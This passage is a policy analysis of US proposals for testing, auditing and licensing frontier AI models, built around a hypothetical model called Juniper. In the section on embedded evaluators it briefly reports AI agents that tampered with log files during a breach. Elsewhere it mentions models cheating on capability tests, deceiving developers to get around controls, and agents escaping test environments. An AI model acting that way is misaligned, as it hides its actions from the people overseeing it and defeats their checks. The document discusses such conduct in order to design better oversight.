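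The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a similar deadline in another proposal, which would have CAISI do the testing. Such a requirement restrains developers only as far as the agency has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. Gottheimer and Lawler's version is stronger because the company must follow the NSA's recommendations if they arrive in time, but it has the same weakness if they don't.

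The deadline could also affect what the NSA recommends. An agency running out of time might send broad, cautious recommendations on the last day to avoid losing its say over the release. A recommendation such as "do not release until the risk is acceptable" would turn a 60-day review into an open-ended one. Congress could require each recommendation to identify a test result and a change the company could make.

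A developer would have to repeat the process after a "substantial modification". If regulators applied that term to every monthly update, a company could have a version under review all year. If they applied it only to new training runs, a company could add new tools to an approved model without another review, even though those tools might make it more dangerous.

### Government evaluators inside the company

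Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy outlined their SAFE AI Act in November and followed with a discussion draft in December. Their plan would place government evaluators inside AI companies and cover internal deployment as well as public release. It would let CAISI limit how fast models' capabilities grow. Most of these measures would take effect 18 months after enactment.

The sponsors also propose safety plans, incident reports, civil penalties and a targeted emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to the announcement from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office. Jacobs argues that "No industry gets to police itself." Maloy emphasizes an outside check on developers' work before their systems are widely used.

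Some companies have agreed to a private version of government testing. In September, Amodei said that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators desks, access badges and company laptops, and Altman quickly made a similar commitment for OpenAI, according to an Associated Press report carried in New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. The SAFE AI Act differs mainly in that the evaluators would work for the government and a company could not make them leave.

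An evaluator working alongside the engineers can see a model months before the developer would submit it for review. In Juniper's case, an evaluator could have raised questions in April, when staff began using the model, instead of waiting for the company to report its virus tests in May. This arrangement is also better suited than pre-release review to incidents like the Hugging Face breach, which began in an internal test.

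An evaluator working inside the company could still miss a breach. OpenAI's own engineers missed the breach for a week. According to the House members' letter, the agents had manipulated log files, so an evaluator who relied on those logs would have seen the same false records. Evaluators would need separate copies of the logs that neither the models nor the company could alter. Evaluators could also grow too sympathetic to the companies hosting them, a long-standing worry about the federal examiners who work inside large banks. Moving them between companies every year or two would help prevent this.

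A limit on the growth of capabilities would be much harder to run. CAISI would need a measure of capability, a starting point and a permitted rate of growth. Suppose it used METR's time horizon, allowed each model to at most double its predecessor's figure, and started from a model with a horizon of 8 hours. Under METR's usual scoring rule, GPT-5.6 Sol would have complied, with a horizon 1.4 times as long. If METR had counted cheating as success, the model would have exceeded the limit, with a horizon more than 33 times as long.

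A bill from Representative George Whitesides could supply better data. According to his office, federal evaluators could ask developers for internal figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of how much work models complete without human review. CAISI would also test directly whether a frontier model can do AI research by itself.

On 30 November, Amodei urged Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train future ones, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. An evaluator could check compliance from the dates and the company's computing records, without measuring capability. But a fixed wait delays a harmless model for as long as a dangerous one.

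The 18-month delay is a drawback because training runs are growing quickly. If the bill became law in July 2027, most of its measures would begin in January 2029. By then, the largest training runs would be about 11 times as large if they kept growing fivefold a year. CAISI would need some of that time to hire evaluators and write rules. But a few evaluators could start much earlier at companies that have already agreed to admit outsiders, and what they learned would help CAISI write the rules.

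### Cantwell's standards and continuous testing

Senator Maria Cantwell published a six-part framework on 7 October. It has no legislative text, but she is well placed to lead the Commerce Committee from January.

Under Sen. Maria Cantwell's AI safety framework, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, would write standards for models that could cause catastrophic harm. The standards would cover loss of control and agents that escape their test environments, and call for closer review of models with dangerous capabilities. They would also address open-source models, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Government and outside experts would test models continuously, and developers would have to give them the access they need. MeriTalk reports that independent auditors would check that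 a developer met the federal standards before it released a covered model.

Continuous testing suits models that change after release. If Juniper's developer added a tool in September for ordering laboratory supplies, testers could examine that version without waiting for a new model. Continuous testing also lets the government find and address problems that earlier tests missed, at least while the company still controls the weights.

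The consequences of a bad test result are still undecided. A committee aide told Roll Call that enforcement would be worked out in discussions as the framework became a bill, and could include civil or criminal penalties. The audits before release would stop a model only if the bill prohibited release without a clean audit. Cantwell has already moved somewhat toward mandatory testing since earlier this year, when she co-sponsored a bill that would direct NIST's AI center to develop voluntary testing standards.

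### Energy, the NSA or Commerce

The Energy Department runs national laboratories that design nuclear weapons and operate some of the world's most powerful supercomputers. Its staff could judge whether a model's advice on a nuclear weapon was correct. Biometric Update expects civil-liberties advocates and industry to question why an energy agency should control access to the AI market. The department would also have to build up its ability to test for some of the other risks the bill covers, such as damage to labor markets.

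The NSA is the natural choice to test models for cyberattack capabilities, because it breaks into foreign networks, helps defend American ones, and already has a role under Trump's June order. Its expertise in biology is much less obvious, so it would need help from other agencies with half of what Gottheimer and Lawler want it to examine.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It looks for software flaws to use in spying, and the bill would give it full access to models that are very good at finding them. Officials might be tempted to keep a useful flaw secret instead of having it repaired. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* objects more generally to a review staffed by the intelligence community and influenced by the industry. Congress could reduce the temptation by forbidding the NSA to use its test access for operations, though the public could do little to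 check whether it obeyed.

Commerce has the most experience with frontier models because CAISI is already testing them. It could publish more of its methods than the NSA, and developers know its staff. But Congress has not formally authorized CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, so a Commerce Secretary could shrink it as easily as Lutnick renamed it in 2025. The Great American AI Act draft would have written CAISI into law and had the Commerce Secretary appoint its director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The same Secretary promotes American technology abroad and would hear complaints from companies whose products failed.

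None of the three agencies is independent of the president. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which supports mandatory vetting, warns that customers can't trust an approval that depends on a company's relationship with the White House. It contrasts the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 with the treatment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it describes as similarly capable. A fixed term for the director, published criteria and a right of appeal would offer some protection in any of the agencies, and an independent commission would offer more. But a new commission would have to hire all its experts and get them security clearances, while Energy and the NSA already have many cleared experts.

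Government agencies and outside groups could also share the testing. Cantwell's aide suggested that tests on biological and nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, while outside groups might be good at testing whether AI agents deceive their operators. CAISI could receive every model and publish the general standards, then send weapons questions to the Energy Department's laboratories and cyber questions to the NSA. If Congress made CAISI responsible for the final report, a developer would deal with one agency and one deadline. The Great American AI Act draft included a small step toward dividing the work, a shared testbed run by the Energy Department, NIST and the National Science Foundation.

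### Would testing slow American companies too much?

The NSA's full review would last sixty days, which is a long time in this industry. When Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, he called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The NSA's review would last about two and a half weeks longer than that six-week minimum.

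Gottheimer replies that his bill is "about making sure" that the country can deploy AI safely and win the race "the right way". Lawler has been firmer about speed. Discussing another bill the two men sponsor, he argued that "A pause is not a safeguard" and that if the United States slowed down while others did not, the world would get someone else's AI, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*. Those remarks seem somewhat at odds with a bill that can hold a model back for two months.

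The bill's design helps answer the objection. Anthropic chose its six-week delay alone, but a review required by law would also apply to its American rivals, so their competitive positions would change less. Companies could also keep working on their next model while the current one waited for approval to go on sale. If every model were released 60 days late, American products would be 60 days behind where they would otherwise have been, but the gap would not grow with each release. Companies could shorten it by submitting a model for review before finishing their own tests.

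The SAFE AI Act's limit on growth would slow American companies, so they would lose ground every year if foreign developers ignored it. Its sponsors would have to either secure an international agreement or accept a smaller American lead.

A short review also limits which tests officials can use. The eight-week novice trial would barely fit into 60 days, even without time for recruitment and analysis, so reviewers would have to rely on tests that were ready when the model arrived.

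### Could the testers leak a model?

If the company stores each of Juniper's 400 billion parameters in two bytes, the weights take up 800 gigabytes, which a thief could carry on a portable drive. Every organization that receives a copy gives thieves another place to steal it, and a government laboratory holding weights from every leading company would be an attractive target for foreign spies.

This objection applies most directly to Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, because it would let the Energy Department demand model weights. The bill provides for classified testing but sets no security standard for storing what developers hand over. In the statements Biometric Update quotes from the bill's introduction, both senators discuss the dangers of untested models but not the risk of theft from the testers.

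Supporters can reasonably answer that the weights may already be insecure with the developer, as William Saunders's 2024 testimony about OpenAI's security suggests. They can also point out that the bill lets the department request weights but doesn't require it to. The department could test most models on the developer's own computers and keep copies only when a test needed them, for example to check how easily someone could remove the safeguards with further training.

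Gottheimer and Lawler's bill would give the NSA "full access", which would not necessarily include a copy of the model. In June 2025, Gottheimer, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence subcommittee that oversees the NSA, helped introduce a bill directing the agency to write a security playbook to protect American AI from theft (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation*, 2025). A Senate companion assigns the work to the NSA's AI Security Center, FedScoop reports. The playbook would help developers and might help testers, but a statute that lets the government collect model weights should also set binding rules for securing the government's copies.

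The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would avoid much of this problem by working where the weights are already stored. They would add some risk, because a foreign intelligence service could try to recruit them, as it could any employee.

### Could the government hire enough testers?

The Great American AI Act draft is the most specific about funding. It authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, though Congress would still have had to appropriate the money. CAISI could also have charged fees to large frontier developers and private assessors, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill specifies no amount for the Energy Department's program.

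Whether $100 million would be enough depends on how many reviews the law requires. Suppose all of it is spent on reviews, and each review occupies eight specialists full time.

| Reviews a year | Testers needed if each review takes one month | Testers needed if each takes two months | Money per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13 | 27 | $5 million |
| 70 | 47 | 93 | $1.4 million |
| 200 | 133 | 267 | $0.5 million |

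Twenty reviews would cover four models a year from each of five leading companies. Seventy is roughly the number of new models worldwide that would exceed 10^26 operations each year under Epoch AI's middle projection. Two hundred would cover nearly three versions of each of those models. These figures are minimums because they leave no time for holidays, staff training or building new tests.

The first row looks manageable. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly argues that, with roughly five frontier laboratories, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a market of private assessors, which does not yet exist. The last row would be a serious problem because the government would be competing for hundreds of specialists with companies that can pay far more. The definition of a "substantial modification" may therefore affect the quality of testing as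 much as the budget does.

Gottheimer's answer to the staffing objection is that relying on outside testing organizations would be worse. He said in November that they can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. His argument about clearances is strong for tests involving weapons. But the government's capacity is limited too, and his bill allows for this by letting companies release their models when reviews run late.

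Even with enough funding, the government can't run tests that nobody has invented. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues against just funding CAISI to run the tests because "the tests don't exist yet", and says that nobody can tell when a system has been tested enough to be called safe. Those claims are too broad for cyberattacks but closer to the truth for biology and deception. Private testers would face the same scientific gap, though, and the government has at least one advantage in closing it, because it could compare unreleased models from every major developer on the same tests.

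## Could licensed private evaluators do the testing?

Under the FRONTIER Act, private firms licensed by the Commerce Department would assess the largest AI companies, so the government would not have to hire hundreds of testers. But evidence from other industries suggests that private assessors are reliable mainly when someone other than the client chooses, pays or checks them. The bill as introduced lets each developer choose its own assessor and does not require the developer to follow the assessor's advice.

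### What developers would publish and report

Every frontier developer would have to publish a transparency report when it released a new or substantially modified model. The report would list the model's intended uses, its restrictions, and the results of any catastrophic-risk assessments made under the company's safety plan. Only large developers would need such a plan, so a smaller developer could legally leave out the risk results.

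A large developer's plan, which the bill calls a frontier AI framework, would have to describe the company's risk thresholds, how it tests models against them, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally. The plan would also cover weight security and incident response. Commerce would set minimum requirements, but the company would choose the thresholds. If the company changed the plan significantly, it would have 30 days to publish a justification. Juniper's developer could therefore publish a looser plan on 20 May, release the model on 1 June, and wait until 19 June to explain the change, as long as the new plan met Commerce's minimum.

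The House text lists four kinds of critical safety incident: unauthorized access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The developer normally has 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

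The Hugging Face breach would probably have counted as a loss of control. But OpenAI did not know about it for a week, and the 72-hour reporting period would not have begun until it did. A company that monitored its models poorly would have less to report. Members of the public could also file confidential reports, which might help when a victim notices an attack before the company does.

Companies could redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but would have to explain the redactions and give Commerce the full version. From 2028, Congress would receive a yearly summary of incidents with the companies' names removed.

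### Following the plan, and having a good one

Suppose Juniper's developer promises to release the model only if its safeguards stop at least 90% of dangerous requests, and tests show that they stop 92%. An auditor checking compliance would find that the company kept its promise. An assessor checking adequacy would also have to decide whether 90% is enough when an attacker can keep trying. The bill gives these jobs to different outsiders.

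| | Annual audit | Continuing assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers | Large and very large | Very large only |
| Main question | Did the company follow its plan? | Do the plan and the company's safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough? |
| Who does it | Any competent third party; no license needed | A licensed independent verification organization (IVO) |
| How often | Every year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |
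| Rule on payment | May not depend on the result | Left to Commerce's conflict-of-interest rules |
| Limits on access | Developer may restrict copying and note-taking | Developer may impose only narrowly tailored security and confidentiality rules |

Neither the annual auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must examine the developer's internal controls, describe any material departures from the plan, and sign the report. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The bill is inconsistent about whether Commerce receives the full report. The audit clause provides for a redacted copy, while the general rule on redactions requires an unredacted one.

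IVOs would have stronger rights. They could see unredacted records, interview staff and examine systems. Their work would cover internal use as well as release. They would send each report to Commerce and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate changes to a finished report before officials saw it. Commerce could also order an extra assessment to check earlier findings or follow up on an incident.

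If an IVO reported on 1 May that Juniper's virus safeguards were inadequate, the developer would have until 15 May to describe its response. The IVO would have another seven days to judge whether that response was good enough. By 31 May, the developer would have to send Commerce a report that included the IVO's opinion.

If that opinion was negative, the developer could still release Juniper in June. The bill penalizes a company that refuses access or misses a report. No clause directly requires the company to make the recommended changes, although Commerce's rules might. The government could go to court if the release violated the company's own plan. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could consider an emergency order. A serious weakness that did not pose an imminent risk might bring the developer only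 bad publicity.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the IVO model, supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses early. One remedy would be to require companies to carry out each of the IVO's recommendations by a deadline, while letting them appeal to Commerce, which would make the final decision.

The bill also doesn't require an assessment before each release. A developer could release a model in April, between its IVO's reports in January and July. The IVO would have to send a supplemental report within seven days of deciding that the new model had invalidated its earlier findings, but it would first have to examine the model. If Congress wanted IVOs to replace government testing before release, it would have to require developers to give IVOs each model in advance.

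### How an assessor gets and loses a license

To get a license, an applicant would submit a plan covering its tests, the qualifications of its staff, any subcontractors, and how it would check that a developer had fixed a problem. Commerce would have to determine that the applicant was independent of the AI industry. Commerce's rules would require IVOs to report their sources of funding and revenue, and to audit their own staff and leaders for conflicts of interest.

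Commerce would also have to find that "every element" of the applicant's plan was adequate to ensure that the models the applicant assessed achieved acceptable risk mitigation. An IVO can only recommend changes, so no applicant could meet a strict reading of this requirement. Commerce would probably read the clause as requiring methods good enough to find weaknesses.

If Commerce refused to license anyone, it would postpone the whole requirement, because the clock on the largest developers' deadline for hiring an IVO starts with the first license. If the bill became law in July 2027, the licensing rules would be due in January 2028. If Commerce granted the first license six months later, these developers would have until July 2029 to hire an IVO, and the first report might not arrive until January 2030.

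Commerce would have to revoke an IVO's license if its plan was misleading, if it failed to follow the plan in an important way, or if it lost its independence. Commerce would also have to revoke the license if models the IVO had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO showed that it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer ignored. This exception protects honest IVOs when developers ignore their advice, but it also encourages IVOs to recommend unnecessary corrections.

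Fathom argues that these rules would make verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes". The threat of losing a license supports that claim, but the bill protects licensed IVOs from most lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct. An IVO that carelessly approved a model later used to destroy $10 billion of property would owe the owners nothing. Without some protection, many firms might refuse the work, since one catastrophe could bankrupt them. Congress could instead cap their liability for negligence and require them to carry insurance.

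*The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer 2026) argues that oversight under the bill would begin too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen. The bill does require developers and IVOs to keep assessment reports and supporting material for five years. But it doesn't specify which decisions a developer must record at the time, and the clause that sets fines for developers appears to cite the wrong subsection and miss the record-keeping duty. An assessor who arrived in July might have to reconstruct an April decision about Juniper from interviews and whatever emails survived.

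### From the June draft to Trahan's revision

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the June discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have required a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire one IVO to check both its compliance and the adequacy of its safeguards. The draft gave companies a year to hire a licensed IVO, even if none existed by then. The July bill fixed that problem and separated the two jobs.

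The sponsors made some other parts of the bill stricter and loosened others. They shortened the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, added help with cyber weapons to the definition of catastrophic risk, and dropped a clause that would have ended the draft's transparency duties after three years. But the June draft treated any failure of a model's "risk-mitigation measures" as a reportable incident, which would probably have included the jailbreak Amazon found in Fable 5. The July bill would cover that jailbreak only if it led to one of the four listed kinds of incident. The July bill also omits the draft's whistleblower protections, which matter to an assessor because employees may know about problems that the records don't show.

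Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, reports that two technology trade groups supported the June draft, but that Lieu and his fellow co-chairs of a House commission on AI said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Outside auditing has been less divisive than the draft as a whole. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said in September that disclosure and third-party audits already had support from both large developers and safety advocates, according to Saxena.

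Trahan's revision would go further than the July bill. It would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, according to the Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. The July bill doesn't mention recursive self-improvement, but assessors of the largest developers could already examine it because their assessments cover internal use. An explicit duty would be harder for a company to avoid. Congress would still have to define "little" human involvement so that auditors could tell which projects to examine.

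Trahan released a new section-by-section summary on 19 November. The full text had not appeared by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The July text therefore remains the best guide to the details of the IVO system, though Trahan may have changed them since.

Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 also relies on private evaluators. Developers would pay these evaluators, who would register with Commerce, and the draft includes a 72-hour reporting duty. Registration could be much weaker than the FRONTIER Act's license if Commerce could not reject unqualified evaluators or remove bad ones.

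### Auditors, rating agencies and aircraft makers

The most direct evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, published in 2013 by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, auditors were instead assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

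The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show which one mattered most. A pollution reading is also easier to check than a judgment that a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. But another assessor could repeat many of the tests behind that judgment, such as attempts to get past a model's safeguards. Commerce could use its power to order extra assessments to have these tests repeated, ideally on a random schedule and by a different IVO.

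Financial auditing shows the danger and a partial remedy. Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, including $27 million for work other than the audit. It approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt, and both firms collapsed soon afterwards. In 2002 Congress restricted the other services that auditors may sell to their clients and created a board to inspect their work. The board found that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinions in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023. It selects many of those audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

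Those results show that auditing remains unreliable, but inspections seem to help. A 2016 study by Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors that the board could inspect with others whose governments refused it access. The auditors open to inspection were more likely to report serious problems at their clients. Commerce could inspect IVOs in the same way, but the FRONTIER Act sets no schedule for inspections and provides no funding for the office that would carry them out.

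Credit rating agencies are a closer match for IVOs because they give opinions about future risk and the government officially recognizes them. Companies that issue bonds usually pay for their own ratings. Moody's gave its top rating to thousands of mortgage-related securities in 2006, and 83% of them were later downgraded, according to the federal commission on the financial crisis. The housing collapse caused much of that, so the figure alone doesn't prove that payment distorted the ratings. Better evidence comes from 1974, when Standard & Poor's began charging bond issuers instead of investors. Its ratings then rose to match those of Moody's, which already charged issuers.

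Fathom expects competition among verifiers to improve their methods, but the history of credit ratings gives reason to doubt this. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, ratings became more generous and worse at predicting defaults. Competition improves accuracy when customers want it, but a developer may prefer a verifier that finds few problems. The threat of losing a license would help only if Commerce could detect a lenient assessment before a disaster.

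The federal aviation regulator lets some of a manufacturer's employees do certification work on its behalf. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, congressional investigators found that Boeing had withheld important information about the plane's flight-control software from the regulator, and that some employees acting for the regulator had not passed on safety concerns. An IVO's staff would be more independent than those employees because they would work for a separate firm. The IVO would still depend on the developer for information, so its right to examine systems directly may matter more than the documents it receives.

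### Choosing and paying the assessor

Conflicts of interest could be worse in AI because evaluators would have so few clients. Enron provided less than 1% of Arthur Andersen's worldwide revenue, although it mattered far more to the office that audited it. If three IVOs served five very large developers, each IVO would have one or two clients, and losing one could cost it half or all of its income.

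IVOs would depend on fees from the AI industry, which is hard to reconcile with the bill's requirement that they be independent of it. Commerce could write strict conflict rules, including a ban on selling other services to clients, but an IVO would still fear that a developer would replace it. Congress could remove most of that fear by having Commerce assign IVOs to developers and pay them from a fund that all the developers contribute to. This would be simple to run with so few companies. The Senate approved a similar system for some credit ratings in 2010, but the final law called for a study first, and regulators never adopted the system.

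Developers could reasonably object that an assigned IVO might know little about their systems, and a company should be able to reject one with ties to a competitor. Commerce could let each developer reject one or two candidates, and it could keep each assignment in place for several years to give the IVO time to learn how the company works.

### Finding enough qualified assessors

Five developers would need at least ten reports a year, a small number compared with the scores of model reviews that a government testing program might have to conduct. But continuous assessment requires people who understand model training, computer security, biology and company management, and IVOs, like the government, would struggle to match AI developers' pay.

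AVERI, a nonprofit that former OpenAI employee Miles Brundage founded to promote outside audits of AI companies, has suggested building teams from accounting firms, security testers, AI safety groups and universities. The FRONTIER Act would allow this by letting an IVO subcontract specialized parts of an assessment while remaining fully responsible for them, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. But subcontractors would have to meet the same conflict-of-interest rules, which could exclude experts who also do paid work for developers.

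The bill would require the Government Accountability Office to review this market every year. The office would count the licensed IVOs, judge whether they could meet demand, look for barriers to new firms, and recommend ways to protect the IVOs' independence. Congress could learn from these reviews that the market was failing, but the reviews would not supply more assessors. If only one IVO had the necessary staff, Commerce would find it very difficult to revoke its license, because its clients would have nobody else to hire.

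Security clearances are another constraint. The bill gives IVOs access to developers' records but no right to classified information about weapons or foreign attackers. IVOs could still judge a company's monitoring, the security of its weights, and how well its safeguards resist attack. For the most sensitive biological and nuclear questions, CAISI or the national laboratories could run the tests and tell the IVO only whether the model had passed.

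Regulation can also help established companies if smaller rivals can't afford to comply. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Scott Franklin replies that the bill focuses on "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models. That is a good answer on costs, because a start-up would need neither an annual auditor nor an IVO. But established companies would still have a less obvious advantage if hospitals and banks came to prefer models from companies with a favorable IVO report. Congress could reduce that advantage by letting smaller developers request an assessment once there were enough assessors.

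## Should releasing an advanced model require a license?

Under the FRONTIER Act, a private assessor could warn that Juniper's safeguards were inadequate, and the company could still release the model. If release required a license, the company would have to wait for a government body to approve the release. Members of Congress have proposed at least five plans that would give officials power over a release, but the most detailed, a 2024 Senate bill, would not require a license.

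### When silence means no

If an agency never answers Juniper's developer, a law that only lets officials object would allow the company to release the model, but a licensing law would not.

A licensing requirement also moves the burden of proof to the developer. If a study is inconclusive, as the 2025 trial with 153 novices was, officials could keep the model off the market, which they could not do without the requirement.

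Congress has replaced a waiting period with an approval requirement before, for medicines. Under a 1938 law, an application to sell a new drug took effect after 60 days unless the government postponed or refused it. When a company applied in 1960 to sell thalidomide, a sedative, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept it off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. In 1962 Congress required the FDA's approval before a new drug could be sold, so a late decision now keeps a drug off the market.

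Whether that caution is worth its cost for a given AI model depends roughly on this comparison:

p × q × H > L

A license is worth having when the harm it can be expected to prevent, beyond what a later halt order could prevent, is greater than what the public loses while useful models wait. Suppose that a three-month wait costs the public $3 billion, that reviewers catch half of all dangerous models, and that a disaster would do $1 trillion in damage. If a halt order could prevent none of the damage, the license is worth having when the chance that the model is dangerous is above 0.6%. If a halt order could prevent 90% of the damage, that chance has to be above 6%.

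These figures are invented, and nobody knows p or H for a real model. But the comparison shows why the case for a license is stronger for open-weight models. No order can recall published weights, so an order can't reduce H.

### Licenses to train, to release and to operate

A company would need a license to train before starting the training run. Officials could examine Juniper's planned size, the company's security and its plan for containing the model. They could not test whether Juniper helps people make viruses, because it would not exist yet.

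Waiting at that stage can also be expensive. At the earlier rental price of $2.50 per chip per hour, 30,000 chips would cost $1.8 million a day and complete Juniper's original run in about 93 days. If the chips sat idle during a 90-day review, the wait would cost almost as much as the training. A company could avoid most of that cost by applying early or using the chips for other work.

A release license would apply once there is a finished model to test, so officials would have much better evidence. But it would not cover Juniper's use inside the company since April, or an internal test like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach.

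An operating license, or charter, would apply to the company itself. Officials could set conditions on its security and internal tests, regardless of which models it was building. But a well-run company can still build a dangerous model, and revoking its charter would cut off all its customers over one product. A charter system therefore needs milder penalties too.

Under drug law, a company may begin testing a drug on people 30 days after it files its plans unless the FDA objects, but it may not sell the drug without approval. Congress could treat AI similarly, letting developers begin using a model internally 30 days after filing unless the regulator objects, but requiring approval before release.

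Sanders and Casar would set the strictest default. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, companies developing advanced AI would have to suspend that work until regulators had established safety requirements. If regulators were slow to write them, all of these companies would have to wait, including any that already worked safely.

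### The Senate plans of 2023 and 2024

Blumenthal and Hawley's September 2023 framework called for an independent oversight body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To keep a license, a company would need effective programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing its data and reporting incidents. The body could audit applicants.

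Those conditions concern how a company works. Juniper's developer could have excellent programs and still find in May that its model helps novices make a virus. The framework did not specify whether the developer would then lose its license. It also did not set deadlines or describe an appeal.

In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a narrower framework, limited to biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks. Developers would notify the government before training a large model and would need a license before releasing it. Reviewers would consider only whether the developer had built in enough safeguards against those risks. The senators left open whether the reviewers should belong to the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency or a committee of existing ones.

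Their framework included tiered licenses. A low-risk model might get a license for open release, while a riskier one could go only to vetted customers. The reviewers could have allowed hospitals and known laboratories to use Juniper while its developer improved the virus safeguards.

The bill that followed in December, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, dropped both the license and the tiers. Under the bill, a developer would run an evaluation designed by a new Commerce office, submit the results and notify the Under Secretary who headed the office. The Under Secretary could start a review, which would have to end within 90 days, and could prohibit deployment after finding that the model posed "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security.

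Suppose the Act had passed and Commerce accepted Juniper's notice on 1 June. The review would have to end by 29 August, and the company would hear the result within another five days. But the bill forbids deployment only of models that the Under Secretary has already prohibited, with no express ban on deployment during the review. The company could therefore release Juniper in June, and if it published the weights, the decision in August would come too late. The bill lets the Secretary set timelines for developers' duties, so Commerce might have closed this gap by requiring notice at least 95 days before release, which would have given officials time to finish.

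Commerce would also have judged added danger by comparison with what a person could do without any covered model. A developer therefore could not defend Juniper by citing an equally dangerous rival above the compute threshold. It could still cite smaller models, so the amount of help a covered model was permitted to give would rise as smaller models improved.

A company whose model was prohibited would get an explanation and could ask for another review, which would take up to 90 days. It could also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who would also have up to 90 days to decide. That would be a weak check, since the Under Secretary reports to the Secretary. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could go to prison for up to 10 years, and other violations could bring fines of up to $1 million a day. The bill did not expressly allow officials to reopen a review if somebody found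 a new danger after release.

The idea of an official veto has returned. Senate negotiators wanted to let the government block unsafe models and to impose a duty of care on AI companies, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A power to block models is weaker than a license unless developers must also wait for the government's decision before release.

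### The MONITOR Act and federal charters

Senator Adam Schiff announced his MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime that requires approval before release. In his announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, Schiff promises "much-needed oversight over the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". It is unclear from these early accounts who would grant approval, what a developer would have to prove, and how it could appeal.

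Schiff had earlier written, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), that he wanted Congress to require independent monitors inside AI companies, which he called one of the most promising ideas. Monitors would complement a release license because they could watch how a company used Juniper before applying for one.

Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, which is still a framework, would license companies as well as some of their products. According to Broadband Breakfast, Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, while a new National AI Charter Authority would approve smaller ones. Companies would need reapproval every 10 years. Executives would certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, and federal safety inspectors could order an emergency shutdown.

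Before releasing a high-risk system, a developer would also have to demonstrate its safety in isolated government testing facilities and get federal approval. Juniper's developer would therefore need permission both to be in business and to release the model.

Jayapal models her plan on national banks, but a national bank gets its charter from a Treasury Department office without a vote in Congress, and the charter normally does not expire. Congress directly chartered two national banks, in 1791 and 1816, for 20 years each. It let the first charter lapse, and President Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal of the second. Under Jayapal's plan, each large AI company would depend on a similar vote every decade, however the charter authority judged its safety record.

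| Proposal | Who decides | What the decision depends on | If officials do not answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework (2023) | Independent oversight body | The company's programs for risk, testing, data and incidents | No license |
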